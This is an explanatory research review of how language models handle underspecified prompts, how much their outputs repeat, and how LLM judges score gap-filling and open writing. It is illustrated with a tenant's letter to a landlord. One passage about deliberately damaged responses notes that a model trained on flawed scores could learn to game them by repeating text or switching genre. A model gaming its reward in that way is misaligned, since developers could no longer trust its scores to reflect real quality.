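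Models did much worse with conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather when it might close a trail. The 22.9% figure may overstate how well they did, because responses passed automatically when the condition didn't apply.

The overall figure of 41.1% also depends on how the researchers found the requirements. About 42% of the requirements came from mistakes that smaller models had made, and larger models probably tend to make the same ones. When the researchers repeated the study with health advice and lesson plans, the share was only 25.1%.

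The requirements in existing prompts were often ones that models met anyway. Only about 14% of them were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list. Developers may find it hard to notice when a conditional requirement is missing. Yang and colleagues estimate how many responses a developer would have to read:

*n* = log(1 − *P*) ÷ log(1 − *r* × *v* × *s*)

Here *P* is the chance of discovering the problem, *r* is the share of questions the requirement applies to, *v* is how often the model then breaks it, and *s* is the chance that the developer spots the mistake. Suppose a fifth of travel questions need a visa reminder, the model forgets it half the time, and the developer always notices when it is missing. The developer would still have to read 29 responses to have a 95% chance of finding the problem.

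### Defaults that change without warning

Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Across prompts, accuracy on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for a stated one. Conflicts between stated requirements caused some of their variation. After the researchers removed the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated ones. So a developer who edits a line about public transport might also change how often the assistant mentions visas.

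New versions of a model can change its defaults too. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Most updates made little difference or improved the results, but compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write skimmable product descriptions.

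This instability suggests that many of the successes came from default behavior rather than inferences about what the developer wanted. If a model inferred that someone flying to China needs to know about visas, it should still mention visas after the developer changes a line about tone. But a model might also make the inference and then fail to apply it among the other instructions.

### Why not state everything?

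When a prompt stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted. For example, models were worse at making an explanation accessible to beginners when they also had to describe the code's error handling. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy in using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 points.

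But models can still be more likely to meet a requirement in a crowded prompt than one the prompt leaves out. In the health and lesson tasks, models met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 of them, but only 59.5% of unstated requirements. The two averages may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference is large. Leaving a requirement out makes most sense when the model meets it by default.

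A detail in a prompt can also mislead a model. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), 47 programming problems became easier for several models, and harder for none, when their descriptions were vaguer or less complete. Nobody seems to have run the same test on prose.

### Searching for a better prompt

Yang and colleagues also used programs to search for better prompts. The searches started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3, which did worst with long lists.

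One program, COPRO-R, adapted an existing tool called COPRO, in which a language model rewrites a prompt, tests the new version and uses the results to try again. COPRO relied on a judge's general score from 1 to 10, which COPRO-R replaced with the average accuracy on every requirement, stated or not.

Another program kept the wording but chose which requirements to include. It gave each requirement a value of 1 if the prompt stated it and 0 if not, and looked for the combination *r* with the highest average accuracy *f*(*r*):

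*r*\* = the *r* that maximises *f*(*r*), where *r* = (*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ)

Nineteen requirements can be combined in 524,288 ways. The program could test only nine combinations, so it used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, to choose promising ones based on the results so far. This table shows the percentage of requirements met.

| Task | Original prompt | COPRO-R | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
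| Explaining code | 75.4 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| Travel advice | 80.3 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Product descriptions | 83.5 | 91.3 | 92.2 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian search gained 3.8. The study's headline figure of 4.8 is the mean of the two. The travel assistant hardly improved with either method. The Bayesian search also cut the prompts to about half their length. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, compared with 53% of requirements overall, which would make sense if models meet most format requirements without being told to.

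COPRO-R may have done better than ordinary COPRO mainly because it cost more to run. With the same budget as COPRO-R on the code task, ordinary COPRO could try 60 prompts instead of nine, and it scored only 0.2 points lower.

Neither program can find a requirement the developer hasn't thought of, because the developer has to supply the list and the checkers. The effort could be worthwhile for a travel assistant with thousands of users, but not for someone writing one letter to a landlord.

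### Evidence from newer models

The three main models date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues found the same patterns with the slightly newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no independent team appears to have repeated the study on the leading models of late 2026.

Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still can't make up for some omissions. Wen and colleagues found that research agents often covered less of what the user needed when a query left out one key detail. Leaving out the user's preferences usually did less harm. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reported that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 points in maths, medical questions and coding. Some of the incomplete prompts lacked facts that the model needed for the right answer and that no default could supply.

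A model can also give the same response every time to an incomplete prompt, so consistency doesn't show that the prompt was clear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each incomplete coding task. All ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test.

### Asking the same thing ten times

Some prompts leave requirements out because the requester is happy to let the model choose. Any single choice may then be fine, but the model's habits become visible when many people send the same prompt.

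Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 models on 1,100 open prompts, 1,000 of them from ChatGPT users. They collected ten responses from each model to each prompt and used a small model, trained on 1,000 human judgements, to count how many were meaningfully different. Two responses counted as different if someone who had read one would probably benefit from reading the other, so a story with the same plot and new names did not count. The counts are rough, because the small model matched human judgements on 79% of test pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix.

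GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different responses out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged 6.74, but many of its responses were poor.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts the team had written. One prompt asked for the name of a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains. Of the five GPT-4o responses printed in the paper, three gave Silver Mist, with slight differences in spelling, and the other two gave Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. When the prompt asked for the best car to get in 2023, all five printed responses named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, while the eight people named eight different cars.

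Zhang and colleagues also measured how useful the ten responses would be to someone who keeps asking for another:

utility = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*^10) × the sum of *p*^(*i* − 1) × *u*ᵢ

Here *p*, which the team set at 0.8, is the chance that the person asks for another response, and *u*ᵢ is the quality of response *i* out of 10. A response that repeats an earlier one adds nothing to the sum. Ten copies of a perfect response would score about 2.2 out of 10, and GPT-4o scored 3.27.

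### Do different models give the same response?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries from each of more than 70 models. To compare the responses, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of the combinations of model and query, the responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

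These numbers look very high beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated queries, though Jiang and colleagues describe that comparison as only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter comparison, using responses to the same query that express different ideas. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different metaphors, but both are short English sentences about time, so their embeddings will be fairly similar anyway. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests.

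Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since antiquity. Without human responses to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people.

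Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories that people and models wrote from the same prompts. They chose 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, using human stories that were each posted within 15 minutes of the one before, so the writers were unlikely to have copied each other. Ten models wrote two stories for each prompt. Judges then read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

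In the largest comparison, an automated judge matched stories by similarity. For most of the larger models, it matched a story to another by the same model 80% to 90% of the time when one was among the options. For human stories, it picked another person's story over a model's only 30.8% of the time. The judge agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons. The human stories were written by different people, so we would expect them to vary more than one model's stories. But models' stories also resembled other models' stories far more than they resembled human ones.

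It is less clear whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) found that responses to open prompts had grown more similar across models since 2023. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 and found that the answer depended on the measure. Different models' responses moved 10% closer together when compared by their embeddings, but 9.6% further apart when compared sentence by sentence. The sentence-by-sentence measure better matched people's judgements of meaning.

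There is stronger evidence that each model is repeating itself more. A model's own responses changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those they became more alike. For someone who always uses the same chatbot, this repetition probably matters more than similarity between chatbots.

### Who loses from a good default

Suppose 100 tenants ask a model for a letter about a leak and say nothing else. Eighty want a friendly letter, and twenty want a formal one because they expect to go to court. If each tenant sees only one letter, a model that always writes a friendly one will please 80 of them. A model that chooses at random, writing friendly letters 80% of the time and formal ones 20% of the time, will please only 68 on average (64 of those who want a friendly letter and 4 of those who want a formal one).

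But the disappointed tenants are all among the twenty who wanted a formal letter, and asking again won't help them if the model keeps writing friendly ones. If everyone saw two letters, the random model would please about 84 people with at least one of them. A model that wrote a friendly letter and then a formal one would please all 100.

The story experiment suggests that models' defaults are close to what many people would write. Human judges compared a person's story with one by another person and one by a model, and chose the model's story as the closer match in 73% of their judgements. There were only 11 comparisons, but the automated judge found the same pattern. The models' stories were closer to the average than the people's stories, which were each unusual in their own way.

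Training may strengthen these defaults by rewarding one good response more than another that people like just as much. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended queries. Scores from the models that developers use to rate responses during training matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or when the responses were similar in quality. A model trained on such scores could learn to favour one kind of letter even if tenants liked another kind just as much.

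People sometimes want a fixed default. Zhang and colleagues note that consistency is crucial in medical and legal uses, and that one person asked repeatedly about the best car would probably keep giving the same answer. The problem is that a chatbot gives the same answer to everybody.

Asking a model for something different can increase variety. When Zhang and colleagues left each model's earlier responses in the conversation and asked for a new one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced about as much variety as the eight people. This worked less well for whole stories. When Thennal D K and Hatzel showed newer models all the previous stories and asked for one as different as possible, the results still resembled one another much more than they resembled human stories.

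Rewording the prompt had mixed results too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking for unexpected imagery or telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the responses that a model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. These prompts also don't tell the model which alternative the person wants. A tenant preparing for court could say so in the request, which would give the model a reason to write a formal letter the first time.

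## How can a text be judged when the task does not say what was wanted?

A judge could check a paragraph against Ruth's finished instructions, which required under forty words, a plumber, two particular days and no threats. If she had only marked the gap in her letter, the judge would have to decide what the paragraph should do before assessing how well it did it. Two judges might then score the same paragraph differently because they had assumed different requirements.

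A request can also be hard to judge because it has more than one meaning. Malaviya and colleagues give the example of "Tell me about transformers", which could be a question about neural networks, a film franchise or an electronic device. Ambiguity even affects tests that have a single correct answer. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) found that 16% to over 50% of the questions in several widely used tests had more than one possible meaning without more context. Models did significantly worse on those questions, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct under another reading.

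Researchers mostly score responses to such tasks in one of four ways. They count the words a response shares with the original, have an LLM judge compare the two, have a judge apply criteria written for that particular request, or ask people which response they prefer.

### Two good paragraphs for one gap

Here again is the paragraph that Ruth lost:

> I got up on a chair with a torch, and the drip is a hand's width from the light, so I'm brushing my teeth in the dark. Could you send a plumber this time instead of using more sealant? I'm in on Tuesday afternoon and Thursday morning.

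Suppose two models have only the rest of the letter. One asks for a plumber:

> Could you send a plumber to look at it? I'm in on Monday afternoon and Friday morning.

The other mentions the ceiling:

> Would somebody be able to fix it before the ceiling gets any worse? Wednesday evening would suit me best, but Saturday works too.

Both paragraphs are polite and offer two days, so either would fit the letter. But 11 of the 17 words in the plumber paragraph (65%) also appear in Ruth's original, compared with only one of the 23 words in the ceiling paragraph ("the"). A common measure called BLEU-1 starts from this share of matching words and lowers it when the response is shorter than the original. A model can therefore score well by using the author's words, even if the response makes no sense. For example, "I'm in the dark on Tuesday, so send a light and a chair" would score 100% before any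 reduction for length, because Ruth used every word in it.

An LLM judge that compares each response with the original can recognise a good paragraph even when it's worded differently. On C3EBench's gap-filling rubric, both responses would probably get a 4 or a 5, because Ruth's original is better. The judge might still prefer the response that asks for a plumber, just because Ruth asked for one too, which the model could only have guessed.

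When a text is judged against criteria written for the request, the result depends on what whoever wrote them knew. Someone who had read only the rest of the letter might require a polite tone, a request for a repair and a mention of two days, and both paragraphs would get full marks. Someone who had read the original might also require mentions of the plumber and the danger from the light. The plumber paragraph would then miss one requirement and the ceiling paragraph two. Nobody would think to require a joke about teeth, so this method gives little credit for a good surprise.

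WritingBench's judge used criteria of this kind. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) applied a similar method to vague questions about images, with a separate checklist for each question. Four LLM judges agreed closely, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the clearest disagreements with human annotators occurred because the judge matched keywords superficially or was too lenient.

Finally, people could choose between the two paragraphs. Ruth would pick the plumber paragraph because Mr Hale came with sealant last winter. A stranger wouldn't know about the sealant and might reasonably prefer the ceiling paragraph because it gives Mr Hale a reason to hurry. A vote among strangers therefore measures what most readers would assume Ruth wanted, which may differ from what she did want.

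Human judgement is also slow. For the Chinese part of HoWToBench, 36 people took two months to score the responses. Human judges don't always agree, either. Feng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between two annotators' scores in their main test but 0.67 in another comparison. The C3EBench paper also reports 0.87, for responses from a different set of models, so one paper may have taken the figure from the other.

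### Checking the judge in C3EBench

Feng and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2's scores matched human opinion. They took 50 instructions from each of C3EBench's four tasks, with nine models' responses to each, and had annotators score the responses from 1 to 5. They then paired the responses and counted how often GPT-5.2 preferred the same one as the annotators. They repeated the test after removing the rubric, the list of qualities to consider, or the reference text. This table shows the percentage of pairs on which GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators.

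| What the judge had | Gap-filling | Outline | Editing | Full brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| No rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| No list of qualities | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| No reference text | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

A judge that guessed would agree about half the time, so without the reference GPT-5.2 did hardly better than chance on full briefs. Surprisingly, the reference mattered most on the task with the clearest instructions and least on gap-filling. Perhaps the text around a gap gives the judge something to check, such as whether a paragraph offers two days. Most responses to a full brief probably follow it, so the judge has to choose between them on quality alone.

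These differences may rest on few comparisons. Every percentage in the table is even, as it would be if the team had used one pair per instruction, which makes 50 pairs per task. If so, the fall from 88% to 72% on gap-filling is a difference of eight pairs, and the true figure behind the 88% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

The annotators who scored gap-filling could also see the reference, so some of their agreement with the judge may come from both comparing responses with the same text. Readers who had never seen the reference might agree less with the full judge, and perhaps more with the judge that had no reference. The experiment can't settle this, because Feng and colleagues withheld the reference only from the judge.

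Even if a judge and human readers agree on which of two responses to the same task is better, that cannot show that the judge's scores are comparable across tasks. The judge could be strict on one task and generous on another without changing the order within either. To test this, people would have to score gap-filling responses and whole pieces on a single scale, so that the team could check whether their scores differ between the two tasks by as much as the judge's do.

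Judges use scales differently. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), four open-weight models rated the same answers to factual questions, and their agreement was only 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Judges ought to agree more easily on such answers than on prose. Some also changed their ratings after seeing other models' answers. Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when the others were all correct and lower when they were all wrong, while other judges did the opposite.

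### Scoring with a tree

When a judge chooses its own criteria and gives an overall score in one step, it may weigh the criteria differently each time. It might average them all on one run and let a weak ending decide the score on the next. For HoWToBench, Feng and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method they call Tree-of-Writing, which fixes the weights before scoring.

The overall score is the root of the tree, with three branches for content, format and general impression. Content divides into four qualities: the opening and ending, language, logic and emotion. Format covers structure, paragraphing, and titles and lists, which a program checks. Scoring goes as follows:

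1. A language model reads the writing instruction and gives each quality a weight, so that the weights within a branch add up to 1. In an argumentative essay, for example, emotion might get a weight of 0.1 or less. A weight can even be negative.
2. The judge scores each quality separately, usually against the reference text.
3. A program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each branch.
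4. It then averages the branches, taking account of how many qualities each contains.

Suppose the ceiling paragraph scores 5 for its opening and ending, 5 for language, 7 for logic and 5 for emotion, with weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Its content score is 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.1 + 1.5 = 5.6. Gap-filling has no format branch, so the overall score combines only content and general impression. If the general impression scores 6 and counts as one quality, while the content score counts as four, the overall score is (4 × 5.6 + 6) ÷ 5, or about 5.7.

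The tree's weights were indeed steadier. Over five runs of the self-planning judge, each quality's share of the total varied more than three times as much as the tree's weights. The comparison slightly overstates the tree's advantage, since a share also changes whenever the judge gives a quality a different score.

To compare scoring methods, the team collected human scores for nine models' responses to 221 instructions. They averaged the scores for each model and calculated the correlation between each method's averages and the human averages, where 1 is perfect.

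| Method | Completion | Guided | Open | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BLEU-1) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Judge that plans its own criteria, ten runs | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Fixed rubric for each genre, ten runs | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Tree with equal weights | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Tree | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

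Simple word overlap did about as well as the tree on completion, HoWToBench's name for gap-filling. It did much worse on guided and open writing. A small English test with 17 instructions gave a similar result. On completion, the longest shared sequence scored 0.85 and the tree scored 0.82.

Word overlap scored two equally good paragraphs very differently in the example of Ruth's letter, but the correlations compare averages over dozens of gaps. Lucky matches, such as "plumber" for one model and "Tuesday" for another, tend to cancel out, and a model that understands the context better may come closer to the original on average. The surrounding text also restricts what can go in a gap far more than a brief restricts a whole story, so good responses have more words in common.

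The annotators had access to the original and knew that it was worth 4 out of 5, which may also have led them to favour responses that resembled it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the judge never saw the originals, and its scores were almost unrelated to similarity.

The table only weakly supports the tree's elaborate weights. With only nine models, a difference between 0.89 and 0.93 could come from one or two models changing places. A judge that gave only a general impression reached 0.90 on open writing, slightly above the full tree, and 0.81 on guided writing. The tree also cost $7.34 to run, versus $1.31 for a single run of the fixed rubric.

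A judge can be unreliable on individual responses even when its average scores correlate highly with people's. When the team compared scores for individual responses to guided and open tasks, GPT-4o and GLM-4 correlated very poorly with people, and DeepSeek-V3 did best. All the LLM judges correlated with one another at more than 0.5, so they probably shared some biases, and adding more of them to a panel wouldn't necessarily help.

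The best argument for the tree comes from a test in which the team deliberately damaged 50 responses. They removed up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeated up to three paragraphs, or rewrote the piece in the wrong genre. The tree's average score fell in every case, by 0.30 to 0.97 points. The self-planning judge's score hardly changed when passages were missing (−0.06) and rose when pieces were rewritten as poems (+0.82). Repeated paragraphs raised the score for word overlap from 24.7 to 28.9 out of 100. A model trained to maximise either of those scores could learn to write poems where another genre was wanted, or to repeat itself.

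The tree also depended less than the fixed rubric on having a reference text. Without one, the tree's correlation with human scores fell from 0.75 to 0.71 with DeepSeek as the judge and rose from 0.72 to 0.75 with Gemini. The fixed rubric's correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.45 with DeepSeek and from 0.72 to 0.42 with Gemini. Feng and colleagues also tried models' responses as the reference texts and concluded that human originals work better. That was true of the tree with Gemini as the judge, but with DeepSeek, references by o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave better results than human ones (0.82 and 0.78, against 0.75).

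### Giving the judge the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues added the missing context to requests instead of refining the scale. They started with 1,881 queries that three models agreed needed more context. Language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, and a set of possible answers to each question. For a query about planning five days in Switzerland, the questions covered the budget, the activities and who else was coming, and the possible budgets were economy, mid-range and luxury. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other.

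Judges compared responses from two models and chose one or called a tie. They did this in three conditions:

- **No context.** Neither the models nor the judges had the answers to the follow-up questions.
- **Judge only.** The models responded to the bare query, but the judges had the answers.
- **Both.** The models and the judges had the same answers.

The study used three pairs of models from 2024. Three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries for every pair and condition, making 2,700 judgements in total. Five LLM judges covered all the queries, and none judged a comparison that included its own response.

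Context made judges agree more. Agreement means the share of judges who chose the most popular option, so two out of three would count as 67%. When only the judges had context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among LLM judges and by 3 to 5 among people. All the increases for LLM judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six increases for people was, in a case where the models had the context too.

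Context also changed which model won. This table shows the percentage of queries that each model in a pair won, and the rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLMs | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLMs | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
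| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLMs | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When both the models and the judges had context, people changed their favourite in two of the three pairs. But the responses had also changed. GPT-4o may have been better than Gemini at using the extra details, in which case people's original preference wasn't a mistake.

The judge-only condition is a cleaner test because the responses stayed the same. There, people kept the same favourite in all three pairs, while the LLM judges switched in every one, although Claude and Llama had started almost level. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check whether a response meets each detail of the context, and that this magnifies small differences. With context, people called a tie in 9% to 20% of cases, compared with under 1% for LLM judges. So the study is strong evidence that context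 affects LLM judges, but much weaker evidence that it would change human verdicts on the same text.

The judges also explained their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into surface criteria, such as style, tone and length, and content criteria, such as relevance and correctness. When judges had context, surface criteria were 5 to 7 percentage points less common. Some of this drop was inevitable, because following the context counted as a content criterion and judges without context couldn't mention it. The human judges with context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing.

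The researchers used the judge-only condition to find out which users a response to a bare query suits best. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's responses for different kinds of user. It gave higher ratings for people with basic knowledge of the subject than for experts, and also for Westerners, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. On a small sample, human ratings correlated fairly well with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly for income (0.28). If this bias is real, a panel of well-off young Westerners might rate such responses highly without noticing that they suit other people less well.

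All of this context was invented. The follow-up answers for Ruth's letter might specify a plumber on Tuesday or Thursday, but a handyman at the weekend would be just as plausible. Invented answers can show that a verdict depends on what the requester wants, without showing what any actual requester wanted.

### Later tests of context

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) used the earlier turns of real conversations instead of invented answers. A model responded once to the whole conversation and once to the last message alone. An LLM judge found the two responses materially different in 44.7% of cases, weighted to represent all eligible conversations. A test that replays only the last message could therefore penalise a model for missing information the user gave earlier in the conversation.

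A judge that has the context may not use it well. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges an explanation of the request when they assessed whether prompts and responses were safe. The explanation consistently helped on one set of prompts but had no significant effect on another.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) is closer to Ruth's problem. Its judges had a user's full history and had to decide whether a response used it appropriately. In the 36 cases where a response used the history too little, human annotators identified the problem 94.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best LLM judge with reported results. Across the LLM judges, 26.6% of verdicts on these responses were that they had used the history *too much*. A judge that makes such errors could read about last winter's sealant and still find nothing wrong with a letter asking Mr Hale to come and fix the leak himself.

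## Do these results show that models fail to infer what a writer intends?

Feng and colleagues took the low gap-filling scores in C3EBench as a sign that models rely too heavily on explicit instructions. It is tempting to go further and conclude that models can't work out what a writer intends. The argument would go like this:

1. Models write weak passages when they have to fill a gap from the surrounding text.
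2. A model that understood what the passage was for would have written a better one.
3. So the models didn't understand what it was for.

It is doubtful that the low gap-filling scores show the passages were weak, because the gap-filling rubric set a higher standard than the others. Even if the passages were weak, that would not show that the models failed to infer what the writer intended, because a model can understand a passage's purpose and still get a low score.

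### Three ways to lose marks

Suppose three models fill the gap in Ruth's letter to her landlord. One of them misreads her intent:

> The boiler has been working well, and the flat is much warmer than it was last year. I really do appreciate it.

This is friendly and fluent, but it offers no days, so "If neither day suits" makes no sense after it. Another model understands that Ruth has to ask for a visit and offer two days, but writes badly:

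> I would be most grateful if an inspection could be facilitated at your earliest convenience. My availability encompasses Monday afternoon and Friday morning.

The last model understands the purpose and writes well enough:

> Could someone come and have a look? I'm in on Wednesday afternoon and Saturday morning.

It still loses to Ruth's original, which has details that nobody could have inferred from the rest of the letter. A judge who compares each paragraph with the original could mark down all three, and a reader couldn't tell why from the scores alone.

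Researchers could separate these causes by showing the letter to several people, asking them what the missing paragraph has to do, and then asking the model the same question.

| Do the readers agree on the purpose? | Does the model give the same purpose? | Likely cause of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model misread the intent |
| Yes | Yes | The model wrote badly, or the original had details nobody could infer |
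| No | Either | The context didn't settle what to write |

Judges could separate the two causes in the middle row by scoring the paragraph without seeing the original. If the paragraph still scored poorly, the cause would be the writing.

The model should state the purpose in a separate conversation, because stating it first might change what it writes. The researchers could also measure that effect by comparing paragraphs written with no help, after the model had stated the purpose, and with a purpose supplied by the human readers. If only the readers' version helped, the model had probably misread the letter. If the model's own statement of the purpose was enough to help, the model could infer Ruth's intent but hadn't done so unprompted.

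Nobody seems to have run this test on the C3EBench gaps. The matching test on United Nations reports offers some evidence of misreading, since GPT-5 often failed to choose the right sentence even though it didn't have to write anything.

### Wishes that a user doesn't mention

The most direct tests of inference come from tasks other than writing. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) had 16 models operate a simulated iPhone in 205 scenarios. In one, the user asks the model to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can share the pair to listen to a podcast. Each person will have only one earbud, so the model should turn on mono audio, which plays the full sound in each earbud. It should also centre the phone's audio balance, which is set far to the right, and restart the podcast, which pauses when mono audio is turned on. The user mentions none of this, but the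 model can find the settings if it looks.

Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following written rules that the tested model couldn't see. GPT-5.2 then checked each run against a list of criteria, and a run passed only if it met them all. GPT-5.2-pro passed the most scenarios, at 48.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. Many of the failures were partial, since GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in an average scenario. GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% of the scenarios, although it is newer than GPT-5.

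These figures don't show how often models miss people's unstated wishes in ordinary use. A model drafted the scenarios and kept making them harder until another model failed or the drafting model ran out of attempts. The team then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so they discarded even natural requests that every model passed. The main results also include no human scores, so we can't tell how many people would have remembered the balance setting.

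Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 runs that met only some of the criteria. Models often acted without checking the user's calendar, the current settings, or similar information. Others turned on a feature but missed a related setting, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. A model that never opens the calendar lacks evidence rather than misreading it. A model filling the gap in Ruth's letter already has all the available evidence in its prompt, so failures to check tell us little about gap-filling.

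### Reading a hint

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) gave models evidence of what a speaker meant and tested whether they understood it. In one item, a timid house guest asks the host, who is sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model has to choose what the guest means from five options, including a request to close the window, an offer to turn on the heater and a suggestion that the host put on a jacket. Most people would choose the request to close the window. The same question could mean something else in a different scene, so a model can't succeed by learning what the words usually imply.

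GPT-4o helped to write the questions and wrote the scenes. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four out of five annotators chose the same meaning, which left 819 items. On 400 of the harder ones, OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the 12 models with 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, and people averaged 88%. (The paper's introduction gives different figures, with GPT-4o in first place at 76%.)

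The selection of items exaggerates the difference between people and models. Arai and Ren picked the harder items partly because people had disagreed with a model about them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%. The annotators' majority also defined the right answer, so people were almost bound to score above 80%.

The mistakes are more revealing than the totals, because models often read too much into a scene. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." This is almost the opposite of relying too heavily on explicit instructions. A model with this habit might interpret Ruth's mention of the bucket as an attempt to shame Mr Hale, and write an angry paragraph.

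Some models could also make an inference but often did so only with extra guidance in the prompt. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, scored 41% on the full set with the ordinary prompt and 73% with prompts that guided its interpretation, for example by having it consider the question, the scene and the speaker's intent in turn. The same prompts made little difference to larger models.

### Imitating a writer

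To fill a gap well, a model also has to work out how the author writes. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this with texts by 400 people, including journalists, bloggers and Reddit users. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked it to write the summarized text in that person's style. Since the summary supplied the content, missing facts couldn't explain a poor imitation.

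The researchers trained a program to detect whether two texts had the same author, and used it to compare each imitation with the real text. This table shows how often it classified GPT-4o's imitation and the real text as having the same author. Results for the other five models, also from 2024 and early 2025, followed a similar pattern.

| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
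| News | 93% | 95% |
| Email | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

The news score is a poor measure of imitation because the program accepted 93% of GPT-4o's articles even when the model had never seen the journalist's work. The blogs are a better test. Giving the models writing samples more than doubled the score there, but the program still rejected about four imitations in five. It was right about 91% of the time on blogs by people, so its errors can't explain the rejections. Adding more samples, up to ten, made little further difference.

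One of the follow-up tests resembles gap-filling. Three of the models also received the opening of the real text, up to 50 words. GPTZero, a program that detects AI writing, then classed 22% of their blog posts as human, up from 9%. But the authorship program accepted fewer of the posts as the original author's work (15%, down from 19%).

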